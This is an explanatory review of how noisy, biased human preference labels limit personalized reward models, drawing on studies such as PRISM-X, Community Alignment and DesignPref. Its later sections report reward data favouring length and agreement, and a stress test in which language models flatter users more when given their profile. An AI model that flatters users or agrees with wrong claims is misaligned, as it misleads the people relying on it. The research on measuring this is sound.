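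$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{2a-1}\right).$$

If Maria makes the same choice both times on 80% of repeated pairs, the probability $q$ that a recorded choice matches her true preference is about 0.89. A model that predicted her true preferences perfectly would match 89% of her recorded choices, and no model could do better without also predicting her mistakes. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling. It is higher than 80% because a repeat test compares two noisy choices, while a model's prediction only has to match one.

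The derivation assumes a stable preference that each choice expresses with some noise. According to *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), this is also the natural way to interpret noise in economics experiments. The formula also requires mistakes to be equally likely on every pair and independent between sittings. Real judgements can violate both conditions.

Imagine instead that Maria has firm views on 60% of pairs, where she never errs, and no preference on the other 40%, where she picks at random. Her two sittings agree on the 60% and on half of the rest, which again makes 80%. But the best possible accuracy is now 80% as well, not 89%. To cover both cases, let $d = 2q-1$ be her reliability on a given pair, from 0 for a coin flip to 1 for certainty. With bars for averages over pairs,

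$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\overline{d^2}\right), \qquad \text{ceiling} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\overline{d}\right).$$

Since $d$ lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least $\overline{d^2}$ and at most $\sqrt{\overline{d^2}}$. The true ceiling therefore lies between the agreement rate and the value from the first formula.

The height of the ceiling depends on the kind of noise. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) distinguishes errors, such as slips of attention, from variation that arises because an item is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure or several options are correct. Slips can happen on any pair, so they fit the first formula fairly well. Indecision occurs mostly on close pairs and lowers the ceiling towards the agreement rate.

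Sittings that aren't independent can make a person's taste look more or less consistent than it is. People may repeat an answer that they remember or, like the designers in DesignPref, can still see. Someone who always picks the response on the left will also agree with herself every time if the order stays the same, even though her choices don't reflect her taste. A real change of mind makes a person's taste look less consistent, because the formula counts it as a mistake.

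### Why agreement between people is a poor substitute

Judgements of the same items by different people are easier to collect than repeat judgements from the same person, and some teams use them to estimate the highest accuracy a model can reach. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper treats as a "practical upper bound" for a model trained on the labels. Its own model reached 65.68%.

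A personalized model could exceed that bound, since some of the disagreement may come from consistent differences in taste, and even a pooled model might exceed it. The experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs and presumably split two to one on the others, so a model that always returned the majority's choice would match an individual expert about 86% of the time. That estimate is too high, because each expert's own vote counts toward the majority.

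*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) handles the same problem by calculating the ceiling twice, with and without the participant's own answers in the group average. For the three experts, predicting each one's vote from the other two, and tossing a coin when those two disagree, gives an accuracy of about 72%. This is the lower estimate of a pooled model's ceiling, and the 71.4% figure is close to it.

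### Asking the same people again

Few studies have asked people to judge the same chatbot answers twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies whether people like answers that draw on remembered facts about them, includes a small retest. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

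| First judgement | Pairs | Same answer preferred again | Ceiling from the first formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 29 | 58.6% | 71% |
| Much better | 46 | 73.9% | 85% |
| All | 75 | 68.0% | 80% |

The last column is calculated from the agreement rates, and ten people are too few to estimate it precisely. If the 75 judgements were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the overall agreement would run from about 57% to 78%, which corresponds to ceilings of 69% to 87%. Judgements from the same person are probably related, so the real uncertainty is larger.

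The five-point scale also had a middle option, "about the same". Someone who moved from "slightly better" to the middle counted as inconsistent, although they might have picked the same answer again if forced to choose. A language model had selected pairs of answers with substantial differences, so the result may not hold for more similar ones.

The paper goes on to train a reward model and test it on the "much better" pairs, where it predicts 72.8% of choices by people it has not seen. Next to a repeat rate of 73.9%, this looks like the limit of what anyone could achieve. But if the participants' mistakes were spread evenly, a perfect model would reach about 85%. The retest is too small to show which is closer to the truth. (Comparing ratings with rankings from the same session is another way to check consistency, and Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, found that returning PRISM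 participants named the same favourite of four models in 68.8% of trials.)

### Shared and individual preference

Label noise lowers the accuracy of both pooled and personalized models and shrinks the difference between them. In a population that agrees on 80% of pairs and splits evenly on the rest, a perfect pooled model scores 90% without noise and a perfect personalized model scores 100%. If noise leaves each label correct with probability $q$, the personalized model scores $q$ on every pair. The pooled model scores $q$ on the shared pairs and 50% on the divisive ones, or $0.8q + 0.1$ overall.

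| Agreement between two sittings | Perfect pooled model | Perfect personalized model | Room for personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 10.0 points |
| 90% | 85.8% | 94.7% | 8.9 points |
| 80% | 81.0% | 88.7% | 7.7 points |
| 70% | 75.3% | 81.6% | 6.3 points |
| 60% | 67.9% | 72.4% | 4.5 points |

A small gain may therefore be a sizable share of the possible improvement. In this example, Lee and colleagues' 1.7-point gain on PRISM would be about a fifth of the possible improvement if participants agreed with themselves on 80% of pairs, and more than a third if they agreed on 60%. But neither the agreement rate nor the 80-to-20 split comes from PRISM, so the true fraction is unknown.

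To estimate the split for a real dataset, a builder needs to know how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with one another. Let $s$ be the share of divisive pairs. Two people agree on the shared pairs as often as one person does with herself, and on the divisive pairs they agree half the time. If $b$ is the agreement between people, then

$$b = (1-s)\,a + \tfrac{s}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{a-b}{a-\tfrac{1}{2}}.$$

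In DesignPref, two designers chose the same screen 62% of the time. If designers repeated their own choices on 80% of pairs in a blind retest, 60% of the pairs would be divisive. If they repeated only 62%, no pairs would be divisive and all the disagreement would be noise. The agreement rate between designers can't distinguish these cases.

The formula is crude because real disagreements are rarely exactly even. Economists who have both choices and stated valuations from the same people can estimate more detailed models. One example in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* assumes that differences in preference and noise are independent and normally distributed. PRISM's ratings might support a similar analysis, but the result would depend on how well those assumptions fit the way people use a slider.

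Shared preferences probably account for a large part of the labels in most chatbot datasets. Even the personal rubrics in Ma and colleagues' work often included criteria that nearly everyone values, such as clear structure and advice readers can act on.

### What fifteen judgements can show

Small samples add a further problem, this time in measuring what a model has learned. If a model's true accuracy for one user is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent pairs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

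$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 65% accuracy, the standard error for a single user is about 12 percentage points with 15 test pairs and about 7 with 45. Averaging over 1,029 users with 15 pairs each reduces it to about 0.4 points. These sizes are realistic for tests on PRISM and Community Alignment.

Adding more users makes the average accuracy more precise, but it doesn't make the estimate for Maria more precise, because that still rests on her 15 pairs. Suppose that a model predicts every user's choices with 65% accuracy. With 15 test pairs each, about 17% of users would still score 80% or higher, and 11% would score below 50%. A chart of accuracy by user would seem to show that the model serves some people very well and others badly, even though all the variation came from chance.

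The same limit applies to finding out which users benefit from personalization. Suppose a personalized model and a pooled model disagree on a fifth of Maria's pairs, and the personalized one is 5 points more accurate in the long run. Her test set would need about 316 pairs for that gain to be twice its standard error. With 15 pairs from each of a thousand users, researchers can show an average gain of 5 points but cannot reliably identify which users benefit.

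Extra users can help with learning, as opposed to testing, when a method such as reward factorization shares reward functions between users. Each user's weights on those functions still have to come from that user's own choices.

All these standard errors are too small if the pairs aren't independent. Zhang and colleagues get three pairs from each choice in Community Alignment, so 45 test pairs may represent only 15 choices. If the predictions for the three pairs from each choice were always all right or all wrong, the standard error would be 12 points instead of 7.

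### Model rankings for individual users

Sampling error also affects attempts to show that people want different models. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. It then compared each personal ranking with the ranking from all users together, counting only models the person had judged.

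Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the models for each user with two rating systems. Elo starts every model at the same rating and adjusts ratings slightly after each vote, while the Bradley-Terry model is fitted to each user's votes. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry. They conclude that many users' preferences differ fundamentally from the consensus and that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

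But with few votes, people of identical taste would also get different rankings. The users asked 59 questions on average, and with 20 models in the data, each model appears in about six of a user's votes. A win rate based on six votes has a standard error of about 20 points. Suppose that everyone shared the same taste and that the models' true win rates varied with a standard deviation of 15 points. A personal ranking would then correlate with the true one at about

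$$\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{0.15^2+0.20^2}} = 0.6.$$

For someone with 25 votes, the same calculation gives 0.43. The 15-point spread is an assumption, and a smaller spread would lower both figures. So the average Elo correlation is not far from what chance alone could produce, though it leaves some room for real differences.

The near-zero Bradley-Terry result is harder to interpret. Both systems used the same votes, so differences in taste can't explain why only one finds a clear relationship. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, while Elo smooths them towards the aggregate. But a user's Elo ratings contain no information from other users. Elo's small steps keep ratings close to their common starting point, but that alone can't make them resemble the overall ranking. A likelier explanation is that the Bradley-Terry fit is unstable when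 a model has only two or three votes. For example, a model that won all its votes has no finite best-fitting score.

They also predicted users' ratings from the topics and style of their questions. On 18 held-out users, this reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry, compared with predicting the average for everyone. However, they chose the prediction model's design by its error on those same 18 users, so the improvement may be overstated. Any real improvement could reflect what people ask about more than what they like, since two users with the same taste in answers might still need different models if they ask about different topics.

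A split-half test would distinguish individual taste from chance. Researchers would divide each user's votes at random, rank the models from each half, and check whether the user's two rankings resemble each other more than they resemble rankings from other users' halves. The main analysis tests only whether the correlations with the overall ranking differ from zero. They could differ from zero or not even if everyone had the same taste, so neither result would show that tastes differ.

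### A search for individual tastes in PRISM and Community Alignment

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, compared people's own preferences with other people's directly. They began with Skywork, an existing reward model, which represents each prompt and response as a list of 4,096 numbers. A direction assigns a weight to each number, and the weighted sum is the reward. Their method, reward basis decomposition, gives user $u$ the reward

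$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V(\bar w + \delta_u),$$

where $e(x,y)$ is the list of numbers, $V$ contains a few shared directions, $\bar w$ is how much the population cares about each, and $\delta_u$ is how far this user departs from the population. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves a pooled model, with everything else unchanged.

The Community Alignment sample has 200 people who judged English conversations and had at least 50 pairs each, with a median of 225. The PRISM sample has 1,029 participants, with a median of 15 held-out pairs. Pairs from the same turn of a conversation were all put in either the training data or the test data, so the three pairs from one choice couldn't end up in both.

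On Community Alignment, Skywork predicted 64.0% of held-out choices before any further training, and the full model predicted about 67%. Removing the full model's personal terms changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. In both datasets, a direction fitted to a randomly chosen other user predicted a person's choices about as well as the direction fitted to that person.

Eldagla and colleagues checked several reasons why the personal terms might have failed. Their training penalizes large personal deviations, but removing this penalty didn't help. Nor did restricting the analysis to the 141 people with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250. They also fixed the shared directions and fitted only the personal terms for 60 new users:

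| Pairs from each new user | Population direction alone | With personal terms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

With five pairs, the personal terms mostly fitted noise and made predictions slightly worse, though by no more than the variation between runs. With more pairs, they made little difference.

### Could the method have found them?

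A method that can't detect individual taste would produce the same results, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on 60 invented users, each assigned qualities to like and dislike. All the users judged responses from the same pool, so the model couldn't succeed by recognizing whom a response was written for. Some users disagreed about which response was better in 37% of the distinct pairs. In one test, a single direction for everyone predicted 52.2% of choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91.1%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 points more accurate than another user's.

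They also planted artificial tastes in PRISM's real responses by dividing the participants into two groups with opposite preferences along one direction. With 15 pairs per person, the method's accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it. In a direct comparison, personal directions scored 88% and the population-wide direction 57%. Fifteen pairs are therefore enough to find a strong, simple preference.

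These controls are much easier than real data, though. The invented users never made mistakes and supplied 240 pairs each on average, and Eldagla and colleagues left out pairs on which a user was nearly indifferent. In PRISM, even the weakest planted preference was strong enough for the method to assign 99% of users to the right group. The tests therefore don't show how weak or inconsistent a taste could be before the method missed it.

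The results are still evidence against strong individual tastes that this kind of model can learn from this amount of data, especially in Community Alignment, where annotators chose between deliberately varied responses. Weaker tastes remain possible. In the earlier example, if people agreed with themselves on only 60% of pairs, even perfect knowledge of their tastes would give a gain of only 4.5 points, and a method that had to learn each taste from about 45 noisy decisions would gain less. Skywork's 4,096 numbers may also contain little information about the qualities on which people differ, because it was trained on general preferences. Eldagla and colleagues accept that their result concerns what the method can recover and doesn't show that individual preferences are absent.

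The pooled direction may also capture some individual taste when people choose their own topics. For example, religious participants may ask about faith more often and prefer religious answers. A model can then learn to favour religious answers to questions about faith without knowing who asked, and the comparison would count this as shared preference.

### The shared direction

The population direction beat Skywork by 2.9 points on users who were not in its training data. When Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves and trained a direction on each, the direction from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own direction did (67.0% versus 67.2%).

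The direction learned from PRISM carried over only partly to Community Alignment, where it predicted 59.8% of choices, less than Skywork's 63.6% in the same test. So the tastes that one dataset's annotators share may depend on its questions and responses, and people in general may not share them.

Eldagla and colleagues found only weak links between the shared direction and qualities such as confidence, helpfulness and fluency. They had a language model write contrasting examples to represent each quality, and the resulting direction depended on the model. For repetition, examples from two models gave opposite directions, so any description of the shared taste in terms of these qualities is tentative.

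### An accuracy too high to believe

Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in the public code for LoRe, the earlier reward-factorization method that theirs builds on. The code stored each preferred response as ordinary text but each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore pick the preferred response by its formatting without learning anyone's taste. After they fixed the bug, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%. According to private correspondence with LoRe's developers, the bug had affected the published results.

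Checking the 98% accuracy against the noise ceiling could have raised doubts about it. That accuracy is possible only if people repeat at least 96% of their choices, far more than they did in the small retest. The same check doesn't rule out the 82.8% accuracy that Singh and colleagues reported for FSPO on PRISM, which would require people to repeat only about 72% of their choices.

### Evidence of gains with real users

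Papers on other methods have reported larger gains from real people's data. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on TL;DR summaries and Chatbot Arena votes. PerSPL learns from each user's labelled pairs, predicts which responses in a large unlabelled collection that user would like, and then trains on its more confident predictions. MRM, an earlier method, learns a common starting point that it can adapt to each person from a few examples. In the TL;DR test below, each user seen in training contributed 100 labelled examples.

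| Method | TL;DR, seen users | TL;DR, unseen users | Arena, seen users | Arena, unseen users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork without further training | 64.5% | 64.6% | 80.3% | 76.9% |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry model | 63.2% | 64.3% | 80.3% | 78.1% |
| LoRe | 65.3% | 68.4% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| MRM | 70.0% | 69.8% | 80.7% | 77.2% |
| PerSPL | 70.7% | 70.1% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

The Arena gains are weak evidence. With 571 test comparisons per run, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and PerSPL leads the pooled model by less than 3 points. PerSPL also learned from unlabelled responses that the pooled model didn't have, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personalization.

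The TL;DR gains are more substantial. MRM used no unlabelled responses and still beat the pooled model by 5 to 7 points, but the pooled model was a poor baseline. It scored slightly below Skywork used without further training, and its accuracy for seen users had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across five runs. MRM also beat Skywork by more than 5 points, but some of that lead could come from learning the workers' shared tastes better. Xu and colleagues could measure how much with a wrong-profile test, in which MRM is adapted to each worker using another worker's labels.

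## What else people's choices reward

Suppose Maria asks about a rash and picks the answer that says her plan to wait a week is sensible. She may like its tone, trust it because it is longer and has headings, or enjoy being told that she is right. The dataset records the same label in every case, and a personalized model will treat that label as her taste.

Random mistakes average out over many judgements, but a systematic influence pushes choices the same way every time. Imagine that people would split evenly between short and long answers if they thought about it, but that length impresses them at the moment of choosing, so 60% pick the long one. If $b$ is the size of this push, $p$ the probability of choosing the long answer and $n$ the number of independent judgements, the expected squared error of the estimate is

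$$b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

More data shrink only the second term. With 100 judgements, the estimate is 60% with a standard error of about 5 points. With 10,000, the standard error falls to half a point, which makes researchers more confident in an estimate that is still 10 points off. The error would also persist if the test were repeated, as would a habit of picking the response on the left.

Standard training doesn't account for this. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain that most alignment methods assume Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option $c$ is proportional to $e^{\beta U(c)}$. $U$ is the option's expected utility, and $\beta$ runs from zero for random choice to infinity for perfect choice. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The model allows for mistakes but has no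 term for a consistent tendency to favour long answers, so training counts that tendency as part of the reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather model people as making sensible use of limited time and attention, and give more weight to decisions that followed longer thought. To try this, dataset builders would have to record how long each judgement took.

### Length and the way of asking

Kirk and colleagues measured the effect of length in *PRISM-X*. In 2025, 530 PRISM participants returned and compared four models' answers to the same prompt. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a response was the favourite by 1.57. If four responses were otherwise equally attractive, one that was 100 characters longer than the rest would be the favourite about 34% of the time instead of 25%.

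This isn't necessarily a bias, since the extra characters may contain a useful fact. In the same study, a language model scored the conversations for several traits on ten-point scales. With length held constant, each extra point for specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher out of 100. But each extra point for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, also went with a rating 2.3 points higher. (Fine-tuning on PRISM made both traits stronger.)

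The preferences researchers find also depend on how they measure them. Participants' ratings and the prices they said they would pay indicated the same favourite model in 72% of cases. Behavioural signs of interest, such as which model they wrote to first, matched their explicit preferences in only about 30% to 39% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. A company that infers preferences from behaviour may therefore learn something different from one that asks for ratings.

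### Finding influences that nobody listed in advance

Researchers who test for specific influences, such as length or flattery, will miss any they didn't think of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to propose influences instead. The method converts both responses in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, with only about four active in any one pair. This restriction encourages each feature to represent one recognizable difference.

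Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the two responses differ, for example that one uses emojis. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the team keeps the description only if the results correlate with the feature's values. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant.

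Researchers can find and describe the features without using anyone's choices, and doing so shows which preferences a dataset can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to talk about their values, but PRISM's responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment's responses differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget travel. Movva and colleagues attribute this to how each team generated its responses.

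They analysed seven datasets, leaving out text that wasn't in English and questions with an objectively correct answer. These are some of the effects on win rate, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Raises the win rate | Lowers the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | Giving direct advice instead of asking a question (+7) | Expressing uncertainty or deflecting (−14) |
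| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Definitive opinions (−8); declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14) |
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset (+17) | Emphasis on environmental sustainability (−34) |
| Reddit | Anecdotes and encouragement (+10); informal language or slang (+7) | Qualified answers instead of definitive ones (−8) |

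The features correlate with people's choices but have not been shown to cause them. They also capture only about two thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing, so the table leaves out some of what these datasets reward.

The examples behind the sustainability result suggest that people disliked hearing about sustainability when it had nothing to do with their question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation for the correlation, because about 75% of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Negatively correlated sampling may have contributed, since a model told to represent diverse values can bring in values nobody asked about. A reward model trained on these choices might penalize mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant.

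Once researchers have found such an influence, they can correct it. In Chatbot Arena, many of the rejected refusals were refusals of toxic requests, and more votes of the same kind would have strengthened this pattern. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety part of a general benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, with no measurable drop elsewhere.

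Some style effects are also individual tastes. In Community Alignment, annotators differed most in their preference for lists over paragraphs. Most chose lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning this preference from 16 of a person's conversations improved predictions of that person's other choices by up to 1.1 points of AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy on which guessing scores 50. The gain is small, but Eldagla and colleagues found none with their personal directions on the same dataset. Removing all formatting effects as bias would therefore remove one of the few individual differences that researchers have detected there.

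### Combining corpora

Movva and colleagues had a language model label 10,000 pairs from each dataset to compare the same features across them. Flippant jokes and informality both raised the win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena. Flippant jokes lowered it in HH-RLHF, and in PRISM informality had the largest negative effect of any feature compared.

Redditors and PRISM's participants could still have similar tastes, because they were judging different things. The Reddit labels are vote counts on comments that people wrote to one another, whereas PRISM's participants rated a chatbot, often on a controversial subject. The same person might enjoy a stranger's joke about abortion law and give a chatbot a lower rating for making it. Conventions also vary within Reddit. *PrefPalette* reports that wordiness correlated weakly with preference, positively in r/AskHistorians (0.12) and negatively in r/HighQualityGifs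 (−0.06).

If a developer merges such datasets, the model learns either a compromise between the preferences in them or mainly those in the largest. ComPRed, for example, has about 50 Reddit pairs for every rated exchange in PRISM, so a single model trained on both would mostly learn what Reddit voters reward. AlignX avoids this problem by assigning preferences at random, but its Reddit pairs are still weak evidence of whether people want a chatbot to write like a forum member.

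Each user in a merged corpus normally comes from only one source, so a personalized model can gain accuracy by inferring from a user's history whether they came from Reddit or PRISM. On a benchmark, this gain would look like knowledge of individual taste. A suitable control is a pooled model that receives the name of the source but no user identifier.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is harder to measure than length, because agreeing with a user is appropriate when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment and kept those in which the user made a claim. A language model labelled each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based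 or unverifiable. It also rated each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test items, the model's judgments matched the majority label of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Equally | Less | Gap | Agrees more, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
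| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that Community Alignment's small gap isn't only a result of its many ties, which are expected when a single model writes all the responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions matter, because Arena's visitors vote for whatever they like, while Community Alignment's annotators may judge with values in mind. Two members of the team helped build Community Alignment, which comes out best, though two other grading models also gave it the smallest gap.

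The study concludes that the preference for agreement is weak and occurs mostly where agreement is often appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gap in favor of agreement was about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Arena and 4 in Community Alignment. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, it was 3 points in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment, but 23 in Arena. The conclusion fits Arena poorly, because the preference for agreement was strongest there when the user was wrong. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 pairs, which would give a standard error of 5 to 8 points, so the −2 in Community Alignment could be chance.

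LLM judges can add their own preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities, and under those for supportiveness, the judge was to reward responses that "validate their views". A small Llama model trained with the 20 sets of instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposite qualities. The team had picked these qualities because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. Among randomly chosen qualities, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

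To see what personalization adds, the team generated 3,298 messages, each designed to draw sycophantic agreement for a particular synthetic user. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile had little effect. When a long conversation about maths, science and coding separated the matching profile from the message, the rate was only 2.4 points higher than with no added context.

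Each message was written for its user, so profile and message fit together more closely than they would in most real conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the experiment a stress test. They also didn't train any model on the human preference labels, so the study doesn't show that those labels cause the profiles' effect.

An average gap of 10 points could mean that everyone slightly favors agreement or that a few people reward it nearly every time. In the second case, a pooled reward model would become a little more agreeable for everyone, while a personalized one could learn to flatter only those few people. Researchers could use Community Alignment to check which is the case.

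### Choices, values and interests

Even when flattery and formatting don't affect a choice, it can be a poor guide to what someone wants from life. Suppose Tom, a student, always chooses a worked solution over a hint. His choices are consistent, but he also wants to pass an exam that he will sit without a chatbot.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong foundation for alignment because people construct them from reasons and values. Formally, a preference only orders two options. It may reflect what someone would pick, would enjoy, or judges best all things considered. Without the reasons behind it, a model can't predict how the person would judge a new case. For example, Tom may want hints at the weekend if he picked worked solutions because his homework was due in ten minutes, but not if he picked them because he learns best from examples.

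People also cannot always rank one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may think neither option is better, yet not consider them equal. If a dataset forces a choice in such cases, it records a preference the person does not have.

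Preferences also change as people learn, reflect and adapt to what is available. Someone used to chatbots that praise every draft may come to expect praise, and a system that satisfies this preference will reinforce it. For these reasons, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a general-purpose assistant should follow agreed standards for what a good assistant does, while still learning about the user's preferences. They accept reward models for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade one value against another.

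They also point out that ordinary RLHF often works this way already, since annotators usually judge whether a response meets a standard such as helpfulness. This is less true of PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators were asked for their personal opinions. The distinction is rarely drawn in the wider literature. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most of them don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in for them.

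### The case for trusting choices

If Tom's choices don't count, someone else has to decide what is good for him. A company, an outside annotator or a model guessing at his deeper values would know less about his life than he does, and the company would have its own interests. His choices may be flawed evidence, but they are the least paternalistic evidence available, and for many questions there is nothing better. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* calls preferences an imperfect way to formulate the problem, but says people turn to them when there is no right answer, as when deciding which of two poems is better.

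Users seem to prefer being asked what they want to having it inferred. In *PRISM-X*, participants rated the acceptability of personalization based on their explicit judgements or stated wishes at 74 out of 100 on average, against 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits. A system that tried to follow people's supposed real values instead of their choices would probably have to rely on that kind of inference.

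This defence works well for matters of style, because nobody else can tell Maria that she ought to like bullet points. It works less well when her wishes conflict. If she says she wants to hear when she is wrong but keeps choosing answers that agree with her, following her choices also overrides something she wants. Such statements can be stable. When *PRISM-X* showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though this is a lenient test because it is easy to agree with one's own words. People who voted against refusals in Chatbot Arena may have wanted exactly what they chose, so reversing their votes needs a different justification, which is the harm that the answers could do to others.

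### Records that could settle the matter

Written reasons are the easiest addition, and Community Alignment already includes many. Movva and colleagues found that 60% of a sample of these explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Reasons can also suggest which features didn't matter. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* asks people which features mattered to them as well as which option they prefer. Someone who likes a mushroom for its colour and shape probably doesn't care about its weight. But people often can't say what influenced them, and few would write that they chose an answer because it flattered them. An influence that predicts someone's choices but never appears in their reasons may be the most informative case.

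Dataset builders could also measure regret, by asking people whether they stand by a choice after living with the results. For example, a builder could ask Maria a month later which answer she wishes she had followed. Her reply would partly reflect luck, since good advice can turn out badly, so the builder would need many such replies.

Outcomes are harder to collect and suit only some topics. Tom's exam result is easy to record, but no comparable measure exists for a conversation about grief. Users would have to name the outcome they care about beforehand, so that researchers don't reintroduce paternalism by choosing it for them. Researchers would also have to assign worked solutions and hints at random, because students who choose hints may differ from those who don't.

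Researchers could use these records to test whether a reward model trained on raw choices predicts which answers people still endorse a month later better than one that discounts length and agreement. If it did, the case for trusting choices would be much stronger. If the adjusted model predicted better, discounting length and agreement would serve users by their own later judgement.

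## Whether benchmark gains reach real users

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 papers on personalization from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. All 31 tested their methods offline, without users, and 17 relied on LLM judges. Only two also ran studies with real end users. The largest experiment with real end users is PRISM-X, in which Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM's participants back to judge models trained on their own earlier ratings.

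### Four models for the same person

The 530 participants who returned did so in September 2025, about 22 months after the original study. They were born in 52 countries and lived in 32, nearly half of them in the United Kingdom or the United States. Each of them compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as Meta released it.
- The prompted model had a description of the participant in its instructions. For some participants this was a few demographic facts, and for others GPT-4o added a summary of their PRISM conversations and choices. The model had either 8 or 70 billion parameters.
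- The pooled model was the base model after DPO training on the preferences of PRISM participants in general.
- The personalized model came from the same base and the same data, but used Li and colleagues' version of DPO, which also learns ten vectors for each user. The model reads these vectors before the prompt, as if they were ten extra words.

Participants held conversations on PRISM's three kinds of subject (open, values and controversy) and on a new one, their emotional wellbeing. For each, they typed one opening prompt, saw an answer from each of four models and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and gave the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

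| Model | Favourite first answer | Rating compared with base | Weekly price compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | | |
| Personalized by prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

This is good evidence that training on PRISM gives its participants answers they like better. The advantage was about as large for emotional wellbeing, a topic the training data did not cover. But the pooled model achieved three quarters of the rating gain without any information about the user.

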